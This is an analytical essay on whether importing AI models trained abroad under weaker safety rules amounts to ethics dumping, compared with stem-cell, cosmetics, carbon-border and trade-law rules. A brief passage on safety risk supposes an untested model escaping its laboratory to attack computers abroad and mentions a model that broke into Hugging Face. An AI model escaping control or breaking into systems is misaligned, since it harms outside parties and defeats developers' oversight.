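The case also raised the question of what to do with sound results from an unethical study. Tufts considered the conclusions valid, and they mattered because one bowl of the rice could supply more than half of a child's daily vitamin A. The *American Journal of Clinical Nutrition* nevertheless retracted the paper in July 2015. According to Retraction Watch's *Golden rice paper pulled after judge rules for journal* (2015), the journal did so because the researchers could not adequately prove that a Chinese ethics committee had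 approved the study or that every family had received the full consent form, and because there were doubts about the eligibility of two participants. Tang had asked a court to stop the retraction, but the judge refused because an order would have violated the journal's freedom of speech.

The retraction came almost three years after publication. A journal can withdraw its endorsement and deny the authors credit, which may deter the next team, but anyone can still read and use the finding. Similarly, an importer that refuses published weights may deter other developers, but the weights remain available to others.

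### Floridi's two halves

The Commission's definition covers only the export of research. Floridi added the import in 2019. In his definition, digital ethics dumping has two halves:

- exporting research on digital products, services or other solutions, and doing it elsewhere in ways that would be ethically unacceptable in the place it came from;
- importing the outcomes of that research.

His first example is genetically modified crops, which some countries forbid farmers to grow but allow traders to import. He considers it inconsistent to ban a practice but allow its product. That depends on why the country banned the crop. If growing it is wrong in itself, buying it from a neighbour is hard to defend. If the ban protects local fields from contamination, the country can import the harvest without contradicting itself. A rule to prevent accidents in AI laboratories resembles the second kind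 of ban.

His second example is a face-recognition system trained abroad, whose importer may escape disapproval as well as penalties. Research ethics committees and public funders can often block the export of the research, but importing the resulting system looks like an ordinary purchase. He calls the import "fuzzier, less visibly problematic". Digital systems cross borders easily, and ethics dumping may have occurred at any of the many stages of their production. Much of the research is also private, so nobody reviews it as a public funder would.

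Read strictly, the definition does not cover a company that downloads Kimi, because its second half concerns the outcomes of exported research, and Moonshot did its own work in its own country. But Floridi also warns that Europeans may "independently" import American and Chinese systems developed in ways the EU would not accept. That warning applies to Kimi, but he would need a further argument for it, because an importer who sent no research abroad hasn't evaded a rule that way.

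### What the remedies cover

Public funders can act on the export because they can attach conditions to their money. Horizon Europe, established by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), has such a condition. According to the European Commission's *Non-EU countries* guidance, the EU won't fund work abroad that every member state prohibits. In its guidelines, the University of Trento (2025) tells applicants who plan work outside the EU to confirm that a member state would have authorised it.

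This rule therefore requires only one member state to allow an experiment. If the other 26 forbid it, a team from any of them can still do it in Kenya with EU money. The team could not use EU money to do it at home, because the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) also rules out funding for an activity in a member state that forbids it. The rule prevents EU funding of research that no member state accepts, but it doesn't require researchers to follow their own country's law abroad. It also doesn't affect companies that pay for their own research.

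Ethics committees are a second safeguard. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, requires approval in both the sponsoring and the host country, according to WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026). But Chatfield et al. found that many African committees lack money, trained members and the capacity to monitor studies after approving them. WHO adds that private companies might not submit AI-related health research to a committee. WHO wants scientific journals to share responsibility for identifying and discouraging ethics dumping.

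EU medicines law comes closer to regulating the import. Since 2004, companies applying to sell a new medicine in the EU have had to state that any supporting trials abroad met the EU's ethical requirements. *Accounting for EU external effects* (van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff, 2026) reports that 27.8% of the trials behind applications from 2005 to 2011 took place outside both Europe and North America. These included 23,165 patients at 1,024 sites in Africa, or about 23 patients per site, so inspectors would have had to visit many sites to check the companies' statements. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the rule gave these patients some extra protection, but they acknowledge a "dearth of data" on its effects worldwide.

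Evidence about the Global Code is no better. Schroeder and colleagues call it a "stunning success" because researchers in more than 40 countries were applying it by September 2020. But they helped write the code, and the count comes from the funding records of two bodies that require it, so it shows where those bodies' money goes but is little evidence of how researchers behave.

Some projects did stop. In 2018 an Italian surgeon and a Chinese colleague planned to transplant a living patient's head onto a donor's body in China. The Italian's university in Turin had already dismissed him after he submitted the plan there, and China's National Health Commission halted the trial, according to Liao and colleagues. A determined regulator can evidently block a well-known project. Whether ethics dumping has become rarer is unknown because nobody counts hidden cases.

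### What AI researchers mean by the term

Van Kolfschooten and colleagues apply the idea to health data. They argue that strict EU privacy rules give AI developers a reason to collect medical data in poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, where the law is weaker or authorities rarely enforce it. Developers can then use the data to build products for Europe. The AI Act sets standards for the quality of the training data in high-risk systems, but does not require developers to check whether people abroad consented to its collection.

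The incentive is plausible, but there is little evidence that EU law causes the data collection. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues describe free internet services in Africa that gather users' data, but they concede that such infrastructure projects may not result directly from EU rules. They also say that companies keep their data sources too secret for anyone to trace the full extent of the practice. Their claim that developers based in the EU can use this data outside the GDPR seems too broad. As with face recognition, the gap exists mainly when an independent foreign company trains the model.

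They suggest that the EU approve AI systems only if the developer collected the data ethically, wherever that happened, a condition it already applies to drug trials. A blunt version of this rule could hurt the people it is meant to protect. WHO points out that medical AI trained mostly on data from rich countries may work poorly for patients elsewhere, so developers need data from poorer countries. It also warns that some will use inclusion as an excuse for practices that would otherwise be forbidden.

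Bélisle-Pipon and Victor, in *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* (2024), mean something different. In their sense, dumping is the transfer of ethical responsibility to people who are poorly equipped to carry it. They describe four groups who do this:

- developers, who build their own values into systems that users can't inspect;
- authors of ethics guidelines, who leave others to work out what vague principles require;
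- institutions, which adopt AI without evaluating its ethical effects;
- policymakers, who impose rules without consulting those who must follow them.

One of their examples is OpenAI's decision not to watermark ChatGPT's text, after almost 30% of surveyed users said they would use a watermarked version less. Teachers and publishers then had to find their own ways to identify AI writing.

In Floridi's sense of ethics dumping, a company that imports a model developed in unacceptable ways takes part in the dumping. The same company may instead be a recipient of dumping in Bélisle-Pipon and Victor's sense, because a developer who publishes a model's weights leaves the company to supply the filters, monitoring and tests.

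### How well the analogy fits

TRUST's three criteria show where an imported AI model resembles the recognised cases.

| Case | Partner from a richer country | Unacceptable under the partner's or importer's rules | Harm or exploitation where the work took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baboons in Nairobi | Yes | Yes | To the baboons |
| Golden Rice in Hunan | Yes | Yes, the withheld information | To the children and their parents |
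| A European company trains face recognition abroad | Yes | Yes | To the people whose data it used |
| C downloads a model that B trained without safety tests | No, B worked alone | Yes | Possibly none |

The Hunan families had a complaint as soon as the researchers misled them, whether or not anyone fell ill. If B skips a test during training and nothing goes wrong, it is hard to name anyone B has wronged. B exposed people to a risk, perhaps including some in other countries, but the risk from training ended when the training did, so C can't reduce it by refusing the model a year later. Any remaining danger is in the finished model, and C can test for that.

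This limits what C can achieve by refusing an import. C's refusal can express disapproval or discourage B from repeating its conduct, but a journal that rejects a paper also takes the side of particular people against those who mistreated them. B's conduct is no less serious, since the possible harm is much larger than in a nutrition trial and the people at risk are never asked for consent.

The analogy fits better when the objection is about how people were treated rather than about testing. If B trained its model on medical records taken without consent, or relied on data workers without basic labour protections, there are victims who could be found and compensated. WHO already asks researchers to check how such workers are treated, wherever they live.

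### Causing, encouraging and benefiting

Someone can be complicit in another person's wrongdoing by helping to cause it, by encouraging more of it, or by benefiting from it.

The British professor caused the experiments in Nairobi, since he carried them out. A company that hires a foreign developer to train a model without tests that are compulsory at home also causes that training. A company that finds a finished model on Hugging Face didn't cause its training, because the training was over before the company found the model.

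Importing B's model can encourage B to build the next one. A company that pays B for a licence or for access helps fund B's future training. A free download brings in no money, but B can still cite its downloads when it looks for investors, staff and customers. Public praise from a well-known company probably helps B more than that company's download.

One company's influence is small, though not zero. Suppose B has 10,000 business users and would start testing its models if enough of them left, but nobody knows how many would be enough. If every number from 1 to 10,000 is equally likely, each departure has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being the one that changes B's policy. A government that decides for thousands of companies has a far better chance, so the argument from encouragement supports a common rule more strongly than it supports a boycott by one company.

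| What the company does | Causes the untested training | Encourages more of it | Benefits from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissions the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pays for a finished model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Downloads a free model and praises it publicly | No | Somewhat | Yes |
| Downloads a free model quietly | No | Slightly | Yes |

A company that quietly downloads a free model therefore mainly benefits from the weaker safety rules. People disagree about whether benefiting is wrong in itself. The case against it is clearest when there are victims, because whoever gains may owe them something. In 1995, for example, a US university collected blood samples from tens of thousands of poor Chinese villagers. According to Schroeder and colleagues, a drug company that partly funded the work claimed the resulting patents, while each donor received at most a meal and a few dollars. The drug company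 helped cause the exploitation, but even a later buyer of the patents might reasonably owe the villagers a share.

If B's skipped test harmed nobody, C has no one to compensate. But C still gains an advantage over A, which paid for its tests, and A can fairly complain of unequal competition, the concern in Recital 106 of the AI Act. A lawmaker could address that complaint by making C pay for equivalent tests of the finished model.

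The opposing argument is that refusing a benefit can be wasteful. If Golden Rice can prevent vitamin A deficiency, ignoring the Hunan results would do nothing for the children in the trial and might harm others. Similarly, a hospital that turned down a useful free model because of how its developer trained it might leave its patients worse off. This argument is weaker when a comparable model with a better history is available.

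An importer can also make itself more culpable by choosing not to ask. Before the public learned of He Jiankui's gene-edited babies in 2018, several American scientists knew of his plan or its result. Liao and colleagues quote the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, an adviser to He's company, who replied that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Developers publish so little that importers often can't learn a model's history, but that is a poor excuse for a company that never asked the developer whether it had run any tests.

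### The objection that strict countries impose their own standards

An importer that refuses imports on ethical grounds assumes that its own standards are the right ones. Floridi himself writes that in digital ethics the other country's rules are "perhaps just different". Van Kolfschooten and colleagues worry that EU action on health data could turn Western norms into global ones. They note that in cases on aviation emissions and animal welfare, the EU's Court of Justice has allowed rules that depend on conduct abroad, and that critics called such rules a form of unilateral imperialism. Supporters reply that Europeans are only taking responsibility for harm they may cause elsewhere.

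The Global Code tries to answer the objection by giving both sides a veto. It describes research as "not a mission-driven exercise to impose different ethical values", and says that a project should not go ahead if the visiting researchers can't find a method that local people accept. This works for a joint project, where the partners can talk before they start, but not for an importer who discovers a model after it is finished.

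The objection is also stronger in some cases than in others. Kenyans may sincerely see baboons as pests, and a British rule that ignored this could be criticized. In Hunan, Chinese rules required permission that nobody had sought, so American critics weren't imposing a foreign standard. Host countries may also accept research for their own reasons, and Novoa-Heckel and colleagues list growth, international recognition and technology among them. They add that weaker countries often negotiate without knowing much about what richer countries would consider acceptable at home. China's AI industry doesn't fit that description of weaker countries, because it has its own ethics reviews and developers strong enough to set their own terms.

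For AI safety, much depends on who is put at risk. A country can decide which risks its own people should take for faster progress, but it can't decide that for everyone else. If an untested model could escape from B's laboratory and attack computers abroad, other countries can object without imposing their values. China could make the same complaint about an American laboratory, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was American.

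## Import rules in other fields that look at how a thing was made

Some governments have written objections to foreign production methods into their import rules. Germany has done this for embryonic stem cells, and the EU has done it for cosmetics and for goods such as steel and cement. In each case, lawmakers with strict rules at home had to decide what to do with the results of work done under weaker rules abroad.

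### A cut-off date for stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, which makes them valuable in medical research. To derive them, scientists destroy embryos a few days old, which German law forbids. But the cells multiply in culture, so laboratories around the world can share one "line" for years. If German researchers ordered lines from abroad, foreign laboratories might destroy more embryos to supply them.

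The Bundestag's *Stem Cell Act* (2002) aims, among other things, to prevent German demand from causing laboratories abroad to derive new embryonic stem cell lines. It bans imports in principle but allows researchers to apply to import lines derived abroad before 1 January 2002. Because the Act dates from June 2002, after that cutoff, German orders could not lead laboratories to derive new lines that qualified.

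The foreign laboratory must also have followed its own country's law. The embryo must be left over from fertility treatment and must have been donated without payment. The German researcher has to show that the project serves eminent research aims and that other cells wouldn't be suitable. Importing without approval or obtaining approval with deliberately false information carries up to three years in prison.

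The researcher can document the cell line's origin or show that the cells are identical to a line in a recognised public registry, so German officials don't need to inspect the foreign laboratory.

The cut-off date became a problem as the permitted lines aged. By 2008 the newest was more than six years old, and scientists complained that the old lines were contaminated with animal material and less useful than newer ones. Supporters of a change proposed moving the date once, to 1 May 2007. They argued that German demand still couldn't cause new derivations, because that date was also in the past. Opponents feared that if parliament moved the date once, it might do so again.

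Many on both sides also disliked the compromise. In *Zur Frage einer Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes*, Germany's National Ethics Council (Nationaler Ethikrat) described the tension between treating embryos as human life that deserves full protection and allowing research on cells made by destroying them. According to The Scientist's *Germany eases stem cell law*, the Bundestag approved the new date in April 2008 by 346 votes to 228. It rejected one motion to ban the research completely and another to abolish the date.

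The opponents had a point that moving the date could lead laboratories to expect another move. Suppose a foreign laboratory could earn €100,000 from German users of a new line, but only if Germany moves the date again. If the laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance of that, its expected income is €20,000, which is a weak incentive but no longer zero. Some people had proposed a rolling date, which would admit any line once it reached a certain age. Critics reasonably called this a waiting period rather than a cut-off. With a two-year wait and a discount rate of 5% a year, the same €100,000 would be worth 100,000 / 1.05², or about €90,700, to the laboratory today.

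The government has to report on the Act every two years. The Bundesgesundheitsministerium's *Dritter Erfahrungsbericht*, which covers 2006 and 2007, was meant to describe the state of the research and how officials carried out the Act. Neither subject shows whether German demand caused any derivations abroad, so the case for the cut-off still rests mainly on reasoning.

A government could apply the same logic to AI by permitting only models whose weights were public before a fixed date. Officials could identify exact copies by their file hashes, which would be easier than comparing cells. Importing these models would not encourage future untested training, as long as developers believed the date would stay fixed.

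They probably wouldn't believe it, because models age much faster than cell lines. If the newest permitted model were as old as Germany's newest permitted lines were in 2008, an importer in December 2026 would be using a model from 2020, two years older than ChatGPT. The government would face pressure to move the date within months. A cut-off would work better as a one-time exemption for models that companies already use when a new import rule begins. It would spare a company like DoorDash from replacing an embedded model at once, without rewarding the developer of the next model.

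### Cosmetics and the evidence a seller relies on

The EU bans the sale of cosmetics with ingredients that were tested on animals "in order to meet the requirements" of its Cosmetics Regulation. Some other countries have required animal tests before a cosmetic can go on sale, so it was unclear whether a company that had tested an ingredient on animals for one of those countries could still sell a cosmetic containing it in the EU.

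Three members of the European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients, a trade association, had run such tests outside the EU so that products could be sold in China and Japan. The federation asked a British court whether the companies would face criminal penalties if they sold the same products in Britain. It argued that tests done to satisfy foreign law fell outside the ban, wherever the company later sold the product. The British court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

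Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-592/14* (2016), authorities may ban a cosmetic if the safety report it needs before going on sale relies on the results of animal tests to prove that it is safe. This applies wherever the tests took place and whichever country required them. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise get around the EU's ban on animal testing by testing abroad.

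| What the company does with its animal tests from abroad | Does the marketing ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Relies on the results in the EU safety report | Yes, if the tests took place after the EU's deadlines for ending them |
| Keeps the results in the wider product file and proves safety in another way | No |

Covington's *Highest EU Court Rules on Ban to Market Cosmetics Tested on Animals* (2016) explains the distinction behind the second row. The safety report is only one part of the product information file. The regulation requires the file to include data on animal tests done for foreign authorities, so a company has to disclose results that it is not allowed to rely on.

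The British court had also asked whether it mattered that the company could have foreseen selling the product in Europe, according to EU Law Radar. Inspectors can read the safety report to apply the Court's rule, whereas under a rule based on foresight they would have had to work out what a company expected years earlier.

The rule is easy to enforce but limited in effect. The Rose Sheet's *Landmark EU Ruling* points out that companies don't necessarily have to choose between Europe and markets such as China. The ban therefore removes the European market as a reason for animal testing but leaves the other reasons in place. A company can also benefit from the banned evidence without citing it. If animal tests for China have shown that an ingredient is safe, the company can pay for non-animal tests for Europe with little fear of a bad result.

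An AI regulator could likewise refuse to accept certain evidence, such as safety tests that relied on workers without basic labour protections. But most objections to imported models concern tests that nobody ran, so the regulator would more often need to require evidence than to exclude it. It could demand a safety file for every model on sale, including results of tests run partway through training. If B never ran those tests, C could not complete the file or sell the model. The regulator would not need to inspect B's laboratory, but it would need some way to detect invented results.

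The Court's idea of reliance doesn't apply well to downloaded weights. A cosmetics company can leave its animal tests out of the report and prove safety in another way, but C can't separate B's model from B's training, because every answer the model gives depends on that training. The idea fits synthetic data better. A developer could discard the answers from an unacceptable teacher model and train on answers from other models, though a regulator would have trouble confirming this.

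### A charge for carbon at the border

If one country makes its factories pay for their emissions, production may move to countries where emissions are free, or cheaper imports may replace domestic goods. This is carbon leakage:

leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad / fall in emissions at home

If a policy cuts emissions by 100 units at home and causes a rise of 30 units abroad, leakage is 30%, and global emissions fall by 70 units. If leakage were above 100%, the policy would increase global emissions.

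The EU's main climate policy is an emissions trading system, in which factories need permits for what they emit. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, or CBAM, is its "logical corollary", according to IEEP's *Is the EU CBAM drifting off the climate policy track* (2026). Importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have to buy certificates for the emissions from making those goods. In simplified form:

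charge = emissions from production × (EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad)

Suppose an importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel, and each tonne produced two tonnes of carbon dioxide when it was made. If the carbon price is €80 per tonne in the EU and the producer has already paid €20 per tonne at home, the charge is 2,000 × €60, or €120,000. If the steel had produced half the emissions, the charge would be half as much. A foreign government can also reduce the charge by raising its own carbon price, which lets that government keep the money.

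Importers have to pay for goods imported from 2026 onward, and the EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as its own factories lose their free permits. They don't have to hand over the first certificates until 30 September 2027, according to ICAP, a forum for governments with emissions trading.

According to the European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025), authorities count the emissions of whole plants inside the EU but have no jurisdiction over plants abroad. The Commission therefore developed a method for calculating the emissions of each product. Foreign producers measure their emissions, independent verifiers check the figures, and importers can use official default values when figures are missing.

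Between October 2023 and the end of 2025, importers had to report emissions but didn't have to pay. In each of the first three quarters, only 8% to 11% reported actual figures rather than default values. The share jumped to 46% in the next quarter and reached 53% by the second quarter of 2025. The Commission's general permission to use default values ended just as the share jumped, which probably explains the jump better than the Commission's outreach, which it partly credits.

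For shipments above 1,000 tonnes, the share rose to between 90% and 93%, so large importers could evidently get data from their suppliers. The EU has since exempted companies that import less than 50 tonnes a year. The exemption applies to about 90% of importers, but the rules still cover 99% of the emissions.

Some early evidence also suggests that the charge affects markets. The Commission, which is evaluating its own policy, cites a study of Indian steel exports in which producers with emissions near or below the EU average raised their prices by 2% to 3%, while prices for producers with high emissions fell by about 9%. But no importer had yet paid the charge, and the price changes don't show that emissions fell. Nor do they yet show how much leakage the mechanism prevents.

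### Leakage and border charges for AI

AI companies make an argument similar to the one about carbon leakage. OpenAI has warned that strict rules would drive development to places with little oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The paper questions whether those places are as lax as people assume. For example, Baidu had to hold back ERNIE Bot for about six months while Chinese regulators completed a security assessment.

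The leakage formula could make the dispute more precise. Suppose a rule prevents 100 untested training runs at home and causes 30 more abroad. Leakage is 30%, and there are 70 fewer untested runs overall. If the runs are equally dangerous, the rule has 70% of the benefit it would have had without leakage. The same figure would be misleading for misuse, because a single published model might cancel the entire benefit.

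A border charge for AI would also need a matching domestic price, because the carbon charge only makes importers pay what European producers already pay. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a system that could create that price. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training and issue tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same amount of compute.

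The proposal concerns developers rather than imports, but a border charge could use the same unit. Suppose permits cost €1 million per 10²⁴ operations, and a developer with poor safeguards needs twice as many. Permits for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would then cost €10 million if its developer had good safeguards and €20 million if its safeguards were poor. An importer would owe the same amount, minus anything the developer had paid for permits at home.

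A charge like this is harder to apply to software because software can be copied. A tonne of steel enters Europe once, and one importer pays the charge on it, but a thousand companies can download the same weights. If each of them owed €20 million, they would pay €20 billion in total for a single training run. If only the first importer had to pay, every company would wait for another to go first. Dividing the charge according to how much each company used the model might be fairer, but the regulator would need to know about every user.

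Compute is also a worse measure of harm than carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, but two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their training to stay below a threshold. They could also distil another company's model, which takes little compute and would keep the charge small.

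### What trade law says about production methods

Import rules like these can conflict with world trade law, which limits how far a country may favour its own products. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's (WTO's) main agreement on goods, a country must not treat an import less favourably than a "like" domestic product. Two products can look identical even though one producer harmed animals or polluted a river and the other didn't.

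In *The Assessment of Environmental Risks* (2017), Ziegler and Sifonios explain that countries still want such rules because a state can address the environmental effects of foreign production only by making access to its market depend on how goods are produced. Their examples are tuna caught in ways that harmed dolphins and shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles.

In the tuna dispute, a trade panel ruled against the United States' import ban in 1991, although GATT members never adopted the ruling. In the shrimp dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted in 1998 that protecting turtles could in principle justify an import ban, but found that the United States had applied its ban unfairly, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. The United States made the rule more flexible, and the Appellate Body accepted the revised rule in 2001.

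In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the EU could restrict seal products to protect public morals, though it criticised how the EU had applied the rule. A country that considered some AI training morally unacceptable could cite this ruling, but it would have to hold its own developers to the same standard. An American ban on untested Chinese models would be hard to defend on safety grounds while no federal law requires American developers to run the same tests.

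Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, apply trade law to AI in more detail. They think that restrictions on imported AI are compatible with it at first sight, because the agreements let countries protect life and health and also have exceptions for national security. They describe it as arguable that these exceptions cover production methods as well as products. A restriction may still have to pass a "necessity test" with four parts:

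- how important the public interest is;
- how much the measure contributes to its aim;
- how much it restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

The case for banning C's import depends on the ban's purpose. If the government wants to protect the public from dangerous models, it could test the finished model instead, and that less restrictive alternative would weaken the case for a ban based on B's training. If it wants to prevent accidents in B's laboratory, testing the finished model would not achieve that, but the government would have to show that refusing the import is likely to change how B trains its next model.

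It isn't certain which trade agreement would apply. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* notes that AI already underlies services such as customer service chatbots. Trade in services has its own agreement, and many of its duties apply only to sectors that a country has agreed to open. A free download may not fit well as either a good or a service. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI at all.

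The EU's AI Act already contains one condition on how developers train a model, its copyright duty. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) contrasts this duty with the territorial reach of copyright law itself.

### Inspection and market power

Each of the three import rules needs a way to find out where a product came from and how it was made. An equivalent for AI would also need someone to verify that information abroad, and enough influence over foreign developers to change their practices.

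| | Stem cells | Cosmetics | Carbon | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable origin | Public registry or other documents | Product information file | Producers' data, or default values | Good for exact copies, fairly good for fine-tuned models, poor for distilled ones |
| Measurable feature of the process | Date of derivation | Evidence in the safety report | Emissions per tonne of product | Date and, with records, compute; the quality of testing is harder to measure |
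| Checks abroad | Registry, with no German inspection | None needed to apply the ban | Independent verifiers | No body with general access to developers |
| Market power needed | Little, since the aim is only to avoid adding demand | Enough to make alternatives to animal tests worth using | Enough to make producers measure and cut emissions | Enough to make developers test and keep records |

The comparison with AI in the last column is analysis, not a finding from the three laws, but other work examines the problem of inspection directly. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a domestic regulator has legal authority over companies that deploy AI inside its territory but none outside it. One possibility in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is a treaty that creates a body with the power to inspect in every member state.

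Trager and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. A certified country would license each company's large training runs, and its regulators would be able to check that a declared run had used the declared hardware. Members would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export AI chips to such countries.

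Similarly, American aviation officials can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if they find that its safety oversight falls below international standards. They assess the country's regulator, which does most of the checks on individual airlines. This approach is relevant to AI because governments would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors see how their leading companies train models.

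C's task would be much simpler, because C would only need to know whether B's country was certified. But the import rule would be very broad. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on answers from Moonshot's Kimi, so if China were uncertified, members might have to refuse an American model. Read literally, the rule could also cover a car whose designers had used Qwen. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

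The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has been cited as evidence that certifying countries can work. In 2022, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. That is good evidence that the threat of exclusion changes laws, but it doesn't show that there is less money laundering, which is very hard to measure.

A single country could adopt a modest version without a new organisation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* recommends that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can. Britain would keep the power to act in emergencies against companies whose systems could cause substantial and foreseeable harm there. This requires much less from other countries, but it does little about a developer whose regulator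 gives no assurances.

A large market influences foreign developers more than a small one does. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) expects EU rules to affect AI developers elsewhere more than British ones would. If B earns €20 million a year in Europe and the required tests cost €5 million, B has a good reason to run them. If B gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe, an import ban costs it no current revenue. Restricting B's chip supply would probably be a stronger threat, because even a free model is expensive to train.
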